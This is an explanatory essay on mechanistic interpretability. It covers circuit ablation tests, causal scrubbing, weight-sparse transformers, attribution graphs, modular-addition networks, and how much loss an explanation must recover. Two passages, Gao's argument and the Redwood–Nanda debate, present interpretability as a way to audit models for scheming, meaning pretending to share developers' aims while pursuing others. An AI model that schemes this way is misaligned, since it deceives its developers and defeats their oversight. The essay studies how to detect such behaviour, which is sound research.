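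Even the order of the arithmetic affected the circuit's score. Suppose the model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.4. Adding up the preferences first gives 3.4 out of 4.1, or 83%. Working out the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 400%, which average 238%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores on their data. Scores for individual sentences varied enormously, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

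Some of this disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. It reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about the positions of the characters, which is the same for every text. If a researcher ablates that connection by replacing its activations with those from another text, nothing changes, and the connection seems not to belong to the circuit. If the researcher sets them to zero instead, the model fails, and the connection seems essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this model because their results had been compared with the circuit for the wrong kind of ablation, but all three were perfect when compared with the circuit for the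 right kind.

Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a circuit requires specifying an ablation as well as a set of sentences. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include everything the model needs to complete a Mary-and-John sentence. If the ablation instead averages over similar sentences, the circuit needs to include only what the model uses to pick the name. Both choices are reasonable, so researchers can manage this part of the problem by stating which one they made. The variation between sentences is harder to justify. Published circuits are also not always as small as they could be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to several and found two from which 20% of the connections could be removed with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

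### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can score well on all these tests without anyone knowing what its parts do, because ablation only checks whether the parts outside the circuit matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests the explanation of what the parts inside do. The researcher must draw a simple diagram of what the network supposedly computes and say which part of the network corresponds to each step.

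Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers and has to tell whether either of the first two exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines their answers. Another part, C, and the third number supposedly have no role. If that is right, then A should treat the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) alike, since the first number exceeds 3 in both, and swapping A's activations between them should do no harm. The procedure makes every such swap that the hypothesis allows:

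1. Choose an input at random, for example (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part in the diagram, pick another random input that agrees with the current one about what that part is supposed to compute. For A, this means any input whose first number exceeds 3.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, with fresh inputs each time, until nothing remains but raw input.
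4. Wherever the hypothesis calls something irrelevant, use its activations from any random input.
5. Run the network's own calculations on this patchwork, record the loss, and repeat many times.

If the average loss is close to the original, the hypothesis passes the test. If it is much worse, the network was using information that the hypothesis left out. All the swaps happen together, so the researcher gets a single score for the whole explanation.

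Redwood Research first applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, testing an explanation its researchers had already worked out by other means. They scored the explanation on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss on shuffled answers. The full version, with three claims about the network's heads, recovered 72% of the performance, while versions that claimed less recovered 84% and 88%. However, 0% is easy to beat, because a confident model does terribly on shuffled answers. At 72%, the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.57 it would get by ignoring the string and always giving the overall proportion of balanced ones.

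The team's second test concerned induction heads, which had seemed to be among the best understood parts of language models. Given "Mr. Dursley ... Mrs. Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "Durs" and raises the probability of the token that followed it, "ley". In the standard explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head looks for a mark matching the current token and copies the token with that mark. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the test, which used a small two-layer model. On text where induction was likely to help, the model's loss was 0.160. When the researchers fed the induction heads a different text, the loss rose to 0.213. The explanation had to account for that difference of 0.053.

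The standard explanation recovered 35% of it. Tested separately, the claim about what the head copies recovered 90%, the claim about how it recognises the marks recovered 79%, and the claim about what it searches for recovered 51%. The researchers then refined the explanation by allowing the head to compare three tokens instead of one and by accounting for other heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. This raised the score to 91%, but only by leaving several of the earlier heads' computations unexplained. A more specific version, in which some of these heads act as if they attended only to the current token, scored 86%. As with the parentheses, the more specific explanation was less accurate, so a percentage means little without knowing how specific the explanation is.

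Causal scrubbing can also pass a bad explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, it cannot tell a detector of one from a detector of the other. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out a part whose only effect on the chosen examples is to make the model worse, like the negative name-mover heads. Redwood Research suggested having an adversary look for such omissions. The method is also too strict with explanations involving continuous quantities, because it rejects swaps between nearly equal values.

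Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later said in a review of Redwood Research's work that it was moderately annoying to implement and made people's explanations look bad, which he thought they were. It also gave mediocre results for the Mary-and-John circuit. He considers the negative results the main contribution and says they led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. Others have had more success on toy models. In one check, the explanation of a small network that does modular addition held up well.

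### Rebuilding a part by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata et al., 2021) includes hand-written curve detectors for InceptionV1, which suggest a way to test an explanation without ablation. A researcher writes the weights of a replacement circuit by hand and checks whether it behaves like the original. The researcher has to decide what each weight is for, so the replacement contains nothing they did not put there. Ablation does not guarantee this, because the remaining parts of the circuit keep their learned weights, which may do work that no one has noticed.

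Successfully rebuilding a circuit shows that the author's method is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the network uses the same method, so the test works best alongside a comparison of the weights. The test is also slow, and a person can only rebuild what they can describe in full.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary models are hard to describe partly because each neuron has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and removed most of the connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be active at once. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread one concept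 over many others, so training favors keeping concepts apart.

To measure the result, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. They replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, not just text resembling the task, so the rest of the model could not supply the context. On average the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well. When they ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

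Gao and colleagues then worked out what three of the circuits do, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes (individual neurons and channels) and 9 connections, and their description lists every part and gives each a function. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, one attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the output.

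Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and the model closes two if the average is high enough. This procedure should fail on long lists, where the extra text dilutes the average. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the full model did fail. Ordinary dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is stronger evidence than a high score, because the researchers used the circuit to predict an error that nobody had built into the tests.

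Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Part of this gap is permanent, because graphics chips are efficient at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Among models of the same total size, sparser ones have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect models built this way to reach the frontier.

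They have therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a translator at each layer that converts activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The results so far show that the two models share some information, but not that they use the same circuits.

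A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), applies the question to single weights. It studies a sparse model trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and, as a control, Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, and the dense models had nothing comparable. The paper also counts the zero weights, which need no explanation, as understandable. That is a fair description of the model, but nearly all the weights in a sparse model are zero, so the share of nonzero weights that can be explained is more informative.

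### Explaining models that already exist

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for models that people actually use. They keep the original model and build a more readable substitute for its neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input instead of reproducing the activations it receives. In the cross-layer version, a feature found at one layer can contribute directly to the outputs of all later layers. Putting the transcoder in place of the neurons gives a replacement model that approximates the original.

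For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its connections show how much each feature adds to later features and to the output. The researchers hold the original model's attention fixed at its values on that prompt. Contributions then add up, so they can trace an answer back step by step to the words that led to it. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing a feature in that model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

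Attribution graphs work on production models and cover a wide range of behaviour, which no other circuit method here does, but they are less complete. As Gao and colleagues point out, they do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, because the method holds attention fixed. The connections between features are noisy when researchers try to read them across all prompts, so they need a new graph for each one. A full circuit description would explain a kind of answer instead of a single answer. Later in 2025 Harish Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to attention by tracing which features make a head attend to a particular word, but superposition across heads usually keeps these explanations from being simple. Gao and colleagues also object that such circuits may partly reflect the researchers' chosen dictionary instead of the model's own mechanisms.

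Parameter decomposition tries to avoid that problem by starting from the weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues introduced two versions in 2025. They write a network's weights W as a sum,

W ≈ P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

in which each P is a simple component and the network needs only a few of the components for any one input. If this worked fully, each component would be a piece of mechanism, and together they would make up the network exactly as trained. Unlike Gao and colleagues' method, it does not require training a new model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) continues in this direction, with sparse pieces of the weights as the material for circuits.

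### Leo Gao's case for stricter tests

Mechanistic interpretability has thus produced clear circuits only in special models, and less exact ones in real models. Leo Gao, writing for himself and not for OpenAI, thinks this is a reasonable position from which to pursue full understanding. He argues that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming, much as a debugger shows a programmer at once what many print statements only hint at. He also argues that such understanding is more likely to carry over to future AI systems, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of when it will stop working.

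He answers the charge that nobody can define full understanding by saying that the field doesn't need a definition yet. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they can choose a somewhat weaker test, improve their methods until they pass it, and move on to a harder one. As evidence that this works, he compares the Mary-and-John circuit of 2022 with his team's work. The older circuit consists of 26 whole heads, each with 64 channels, and ignores the neurons. The new ones explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a harsher ablation. His next milestone is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, which might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He allows that full understanding may be impossible.

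The comparison is weaker than it looks, as Gao partly concedes, because his team trained its models to be explainable, while Wang and colleagues explained an existing model. The new circuits also fall short of causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues report that parts they describe as meaning the same thing often can't be swapped for each other, and that replacing the irrelevant parts with activations from random text, instead of averages, is a much harder test for the circuits to pass. Gao's argument also depends on researchers continuing to choose harder tests. He recognises that they have little incentive to, since passing a stricter test doesn't make a circuit look more impressive, and he asks the field to reward rigour more.

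Even a circuit that passed every test would leave out most of the network. The four central components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and other components left out of the simplified diagram have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced that circuit without knowing the task in advance, which would make it hard to find behaviours that nobody has thought to test. Some of the nodes also have other functions elsewhere. In more capable models, the circuits for complex behaviour would be so large that people would probably need AI systems to read them, and Gao and colleagues accept that some of that behaviour may have no simple description.

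## Modular addition: a small network explained almost completely

A circuit can cover nearly all of a network that performs only one task. The most thoroughly explained network of this kind adds two numbers modulo 113. Modulo 113, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so the number after 112 is 0, and 100 + 20 is 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, few enough to check every one.

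Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task. Their main network has one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and roughly 226,000 weights. It reads a, b and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it produces 113 scores, one for each possible answer. Neel Nanda told the podcast AXRP that he was holding himself to an "extremely high standard", which was to know which algorithms a network runs between its input and its output. He later argued for pursuing only as much understanding as a task needs.

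### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 1, the numbers go around the circle in order. If k is 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the one before. For any k, adding 113 to a number moves it a whole number of turns, back to the same angle, so adding angles matches addition modulo 113.

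The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, the table that turns each input into a list of activations, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The last weights hold cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c, and use them to compute
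   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The network does this at five frequencies and adds up the results to get the score for c.

A cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. The right answer c makes a + b − c either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns at every frequency and c gets the highest possible score.

For example, 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4° further around the circle than the last, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.975. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623 and a sine of (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782. These are the coordinates of the number 1, at 51.4°. Step 3 gives the answer 1 a score of 0.623² + 0.782² = 1. The answer 2, with cosine −0.223 and sine 0.975, scores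 (0.623)(−0.223) + (0.782)(0.975) = 0.62.

| Frequency | Score for 1 (right) | Score for 2 (wrong) | Score for 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Total | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The table shows why one frequency is not enough. At each frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, but these wrong answers differ between frequencies, so only the right answer has a high total when the scores are added. Using several frequencies matters more with a modulus of 113, because at any single frequency the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1.

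### Checking the algorithm against the network

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by noticing that nearly everything in the network was periodic. They used a Fourier transform to break the embedding down into waves of different frequencies, and only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size. Later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They then checked the steps against the weights. The map from the neurons to the scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the map's size. Along those ten directions, the neurons' activations should be multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and these formulas account for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation. A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, 113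 for each pair of inputs.

The researchers also put pieces of the algorithm in place of parts of the network and measured the loss on the pairs it had not trained on:

| What the researchers changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00000024 |
| Replaced 433 neurons with formulas in one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Kept only the ten predicted directions of the neurons' output | 0.00000012 |
| Kept everything except those ten directions | 5.27 |
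| Replaced the scores with the five fitted cosines | 0.00000005 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. This is much stronger evidence than the Mary-and-John circuit's 87%, because it covers every possible input, and the internal steps as well as the outputs.

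Several replacements improved the network. The explanation describes a cleaner adder than the network itself and treats the difference as noise. Vaintrob's standard permits this, but part of what the network computes remains unexplained. The other 79 neurons did not closely fit a single-frequency formula.

### How the algorithm formed

The network learned in an odd way, which gave Nanda and colleagues another test. They trained it on 30% of the pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

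Knowing which frequencies mattered, the researchers could go back to earlier versions of the network and measure two things. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the algorithm takes shape. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs without those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. These showed three phases:

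- Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
- Up to pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, though accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed.
- Up to pass 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers, and the jump in accuracy came here.

The apparently sudden jump came after the algorithm had formed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never made the jump. Nanda said on AXRP that he had worked to understand the finished network and that the story of its training "just fell out".

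The measures require knowing the final algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues describe a later account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on too little data.

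### A different algorithm for the same task

Nanda and colleagues found similar results in networks with other depths and prime moduli, which suggested that transformers generally add by rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found an exception after a small change to the architecture. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose heads always gave every position the same attention. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and concluded that the network with constant attention used a different one, which they called the Pizza.

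The Clock has to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Ordinary attention can do this, because the amount of attention a head pays depends on the input and multiplies the information it moves. With constant attention, a network can only add the two embeddings together before they reach the neurons. The Pizza therefore works with the point halfway between a and b inside the circle:

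midpoint of a and b = cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

The part in square brackets is a direction that depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The area around each line is a pair of opposite pizza slices, and the network has to determine which pair the midpoint is in. This takes only an absolute value, which neurons easily compute. The score for c becomes

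|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor lowers the Pizza's score for the right answer when a and b are far apart on the circle. Modulo 7, both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 equal 1. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the Pizza gives it 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. If a and b are exactly opposite, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which isn't in any one slice.

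Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference. The score of the right answer depended heavily on a − b in the network with constant attention, but not in the ordinary one. In the network with constant attention, a small change to the embedding of a also had nearly the same effect on the scores as a small change to the embedding of b (a similarity of 99%, against 33% in the ordinary network), as it should if only the midpoint matters. When the researchers reduced that network's embeddings to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm at once, or arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. Researchers therefore could not assume that an explanation of one network would hold for another trained on the same task.

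### Inside the neurons

Both accounts described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons computed the outputs from the inputs. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to each neuron's activations, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed what the layer did by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons do this computation in networks with constant attention.

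Each neuron in these networks has a main frequency k and a phase φ, which is its own position on the circle (k here includes the factor 2π/59). The neuron responds to the pair (a, b) with the positive part of cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ), and contributes to the score for c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. If a network had infinitely many such neurons, with phases spread evenly round the circle, the sum of their contributions would be an integral:

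∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the cosine used in the algorithm. A real network has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve, one for each neuron. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%.

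They also used this interpretation to prove, from the weights alone, upper bounds on the error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The bounds help test the explanation, because one that missed the mechanism would probably give no bound at all, but they are far above the true error. Yip and colleagues say the gap exists because they do not fully understand how the errors of unevenly spaced rectangles cancel out.

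Their work also corrected the Pizza account. The Clock formula matched the full scores of their supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, with a fit of 0.98 against 0.86, because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. Numbers on opposite sides of one circle are close together on a circle with twice the frequency, so this response helps exactly where the Pizza algorithm fails. Zhong and colleagues had seen the doubled frequencies in their own network but concluded that these hardly affected its predictions.

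Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. The doubled phase held strongly at every frequency in 78 of those 100, and the phases were roughly evenly spread in 54 of the 100. The integral therefore describes a common pattern well, but not every network.

### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different

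McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues questioned the distinction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They argued that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem says, for example, that a whole number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13, so if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in trained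 networks across a wide range of moduli.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the neurons in the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs for one frequency formed the same flat disc, the shape expected of the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks were also very similar across the two kinds of attention. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

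If this is right, it changes step 2 of Nanda's algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads approximately multiply waves in a by waves in b. On the new account, the heads mostly add the waves and the neurons multiply them. The circles, the few frequencies and the final cosines are unaffected.

The correction is less decisive than its wording suggests, though. The two kinds of network still differed by a small but statistically significant amount, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves found a very strong difference on Zhong's measure of how changes to a and b affect the scores. They also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive a term in a + b, so attention does a little of the multiplying.

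McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to two programs that run the same standard search procedure, one using a list and the other a queue. Whether the two programs are the same depends on the level of description. The evidence that networks share one algorithm is good if they are described in terms of groups of numbers and their overlaps, and weaker if they are described in terms of what the attention heads do.

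### Networks trained on other group operations

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, a rule that combines two things of some kind into a third and obeys certain laws. Shuffling cards is another, since two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda proposed that networks handle all such operations the way Nanda's network handles addition. A network would represent each shuffle as a matrix and combine two shuffles by multiplying their matrices, much as the addition network combines two numbers by adding angles.

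In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and, as McCracken and colleagues recount, found that the networks relied instead on cosets, subsets such as all the shuffles that send the top card to a given position. Later that year, Wilson Wu and colleagues pointed out that the two explanations were incompatible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this case in *Evaluating Explanations* to show that the field has no agreed way of choosing between rival explanations of the same model. McCracken and colleagues suggest that the coset account fits with their own, because their groups of nearby numbers are a looser kind of coset, but they only conjecture that a single algorithm covers all group operations.

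### How much is finished

The account of Nanda's network explains, to a reader who knows some trigonometry, which answer the network gives for each of the 12,769 inputs and why that answer gets the highest score. By that standard, it is nearly complete. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. But in 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by He, Wang and colleagues, offered a "full mechanistic interpretation" of networks for the same task, on the grounds that earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine into a solution.

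He and colleagues studied a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, mostly on addition modulo 23. Each neuron alone gives a noisy signal, but they proved that the noise cancels when the neurons at each frequency have evenly balanced phases, so their combined output works like a majority vote. They also examined why training gives each neuron a single frequency. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency that starts out strongest, with its input and output phases best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others.

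That question is still under study. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), which appeared eight months later, earlier studies had shown that waves can represent modular addition but had not fully explained why training should find them. The paper's explanation starts from statistics of the training data. These results, like the integral of Yip and colleagues, concern networks that differ from the one Nanda and his colleagues analyzed, so together they do not give a finished explanation of that network.

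### What addition has and language lacks

The existing mathematics of modular addition helped Nanda and colleagues a great deal. Once they saw periodic patterns in the weights, they could use the Fourier transform to reduce the network to five frequencies, and school trigonometry to work out what the frequencies were for. Every number also plays the same role in modular addition, so one formula covers all 113 of them. Words don't have this symmetry, and nobody has a formula for the next word that researchers could look for in a language model's weights.

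The task also has a rule with no exceptions, which made the memorised answers unnecessary and let weight decay remove them. A language model has to keep many facts that no rule supplies, such as the names of capital cities. Nanda and colleagues add that even this analysis, of a network with a single circuit, took a lot of manual work.

Some of the structure found in the small networks also appears in a language model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights. The model uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The mechanism consists of circles, as in the small networks, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Llama does the sum in base ten even for months, where someone reasoning from the small networks might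 have expected a circle of period twelve.

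## How much of a model an explanation must account for

Nanda and colleagues could check their account of the addition network against every possible input. Nobody can do this for a language model, so researchers take a sample of ordinary text and measure how much of the model's performance survives when an explanation stands in for some part of it. The usual score is the fraction of loss recovered:

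fraction of loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) ÷ (L_ablated − L_model)

L_model is the intact model's loss, L_ablated is its loss after researchers ablate the part they want to explain, and L_explained is its loss when the explanation replaces that part. An explanation scores 100% if the loss stays the same as the intact model's and 0% if it rises as much as it does under ablation. In Redwood's test of induction heads, ablation raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the standard explanation scored 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Redwood's researchers note in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* that the score is not really a fraction. It falls below zero if the explanation raises the loss more than ablation does, and it exceeds 100% if the explanation gives a lower loss than the original part.

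As with circuits, the score depends heavily on the ablation, because a more damaging ablation raises L_ablated and gives every explanation a higher score. Recovering 80% of what one attention head contributes is also a much smaller achievement than recovering 80% of what the whole model does.

### The argument for 99%

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) is a debate about how high the score has to be. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research were sceptical of the field, and Neel Nanda defended it. They cared most about using interpretability to audit a powerful model for scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

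Sceptics argue that an explanation could recover 90% of the loss and cover only things that a harmless model also does. They start from the observation that a strong model shares most of its score with weaker ones, which Vaintrob later illustrated with n-gram tables. Shlegeris said that GPT-2 small is already most of the way from an ablated model to GPT-4. Even a weak model has learned basic grammar, which lowers the loss a great deal. The sceptics expect the dangers worth looking for to come from abilities that weak models lack, and those abilities account for only the last few per cent of the score.

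Suppose, using invented figures, that a large model has a loss of 2.0, a smaller model has a loss of 2.1, and ablation raises the large model's loss to 7.0. The whole range to explain is 5.0, and the large model's lead over the smaller one is 0.1, a fiftieth of that range. If f is the fraction of loss recovered, the explanation preserves 1 − 50(1 − f) of the lead, so an explanation that recovers 98% of the loss preserves none of the lead.

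| Fraction of loss recovered | Loss with the explanation | Share of the large model's lead preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.005 | 95% |
| 99% | 2.05 | 50% |
| 98% | 2.1 | 0% |
| 90% | 2.5 | −400% |

An explanation that recovers 98% only matches the smaller model, and one that recovers 90% is far worse. Nanda suggested scoring explanations by how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 they cover. Shlegeris answered that this was only a rescaling. The formula shows that he is right, since the new score adds no information, though it makes the shortfall easier to see.

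Greenblatt estimated that any score below 98%, with simple statistics of single words or word pairs as the baseline, would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. He thought the right threshold for large models was about 99%. He called these estimates napkin math and said he should double-check the numbers. Nanda had doubted that anything like 99% was necessary, but found the comparison compelling.

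The argument does not show that an explanation scoring 90% must be worthless. Greenblatt granted that such an explanation might fail on grammar and still capture something that only GPT-4 can do. His point was that no one could tell from the score whether it did. An explanation that scores above the smaller model must do better than that model on at least some of the text, but one that scores below it might not do better on any.

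Six months later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions on the activations at one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. They then replaced those activations with the autoencoder's approximation. This avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activations to zero, but GPT-4 now predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Gao and colleagues prefer the second measure because zeroing a whole layer's activations damages a model so badly that even a very poor explanation scores well on the first.

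Even the 10% figure overstates how well the model is understood. The autoencoder supplied the exact strength of every active direction, whereas a person would have only a description of what each direction means. The team also replaced activations at only one layer, and GPT-4's own weights computed everything else.

### Induction heads

The participants in the dialogue disagreed about whether the field's best-known components had explanations at all. Shlegeris claimed that induction heads do not exist, if the term means heads whose behaviour the induction hypothesis explains well. He first guessed that the hypothesis might be less than 1% of an explanation. Nanda asked whether he meant that replacing the heads with a short program doing strict induction would recover only 1% of the loss. Shlegeris thought it would recover more, perhaps 10–20%. Greenblatt agreed, citing the causal scrubbing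 results.

Redwood's published score of 35% for the strict hypothesis came from a small model without neurons, tested on text chosen to favour induction. The 10–20% figure was an off-the-cuff estimate, and the score for a larger model on ordinary text might well be lower than 35%.

Nanda expected many variants of these heads, such as ones that match a longer run of words before copying what followed it, and did not claim that they do only strict induction. He was impressed that some heads seem devoted to this kind of work while others have nothing to do with it, and that the pattern recurs in models with up to 13 billion weights. Some of the disagreement is about what "induction head" means. *Some common confusion about induction heads* explains that Anthropic defined the term twice, once as a mechanism in two-layer models and once as a behaviour on repeated random text. A head can fit the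 second definition even if nobody knows its mechanism.

Later work found variants of the induction head. Saanum (2025) studied five induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using texts in which the same token was followed by different tokens at different points. Strict induction doesn't favor any of these successors over the others, but the heads generally used the words before the token to attend to the right one. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates heads that copy the next token from heads that copy whole words. The word-copying heads also make the later fragments of a word more likely, which suggests that they carry a representation of the entire word. All of these heads can fairly be described as doing induction, but that description leaves out most of what distinguishes them.

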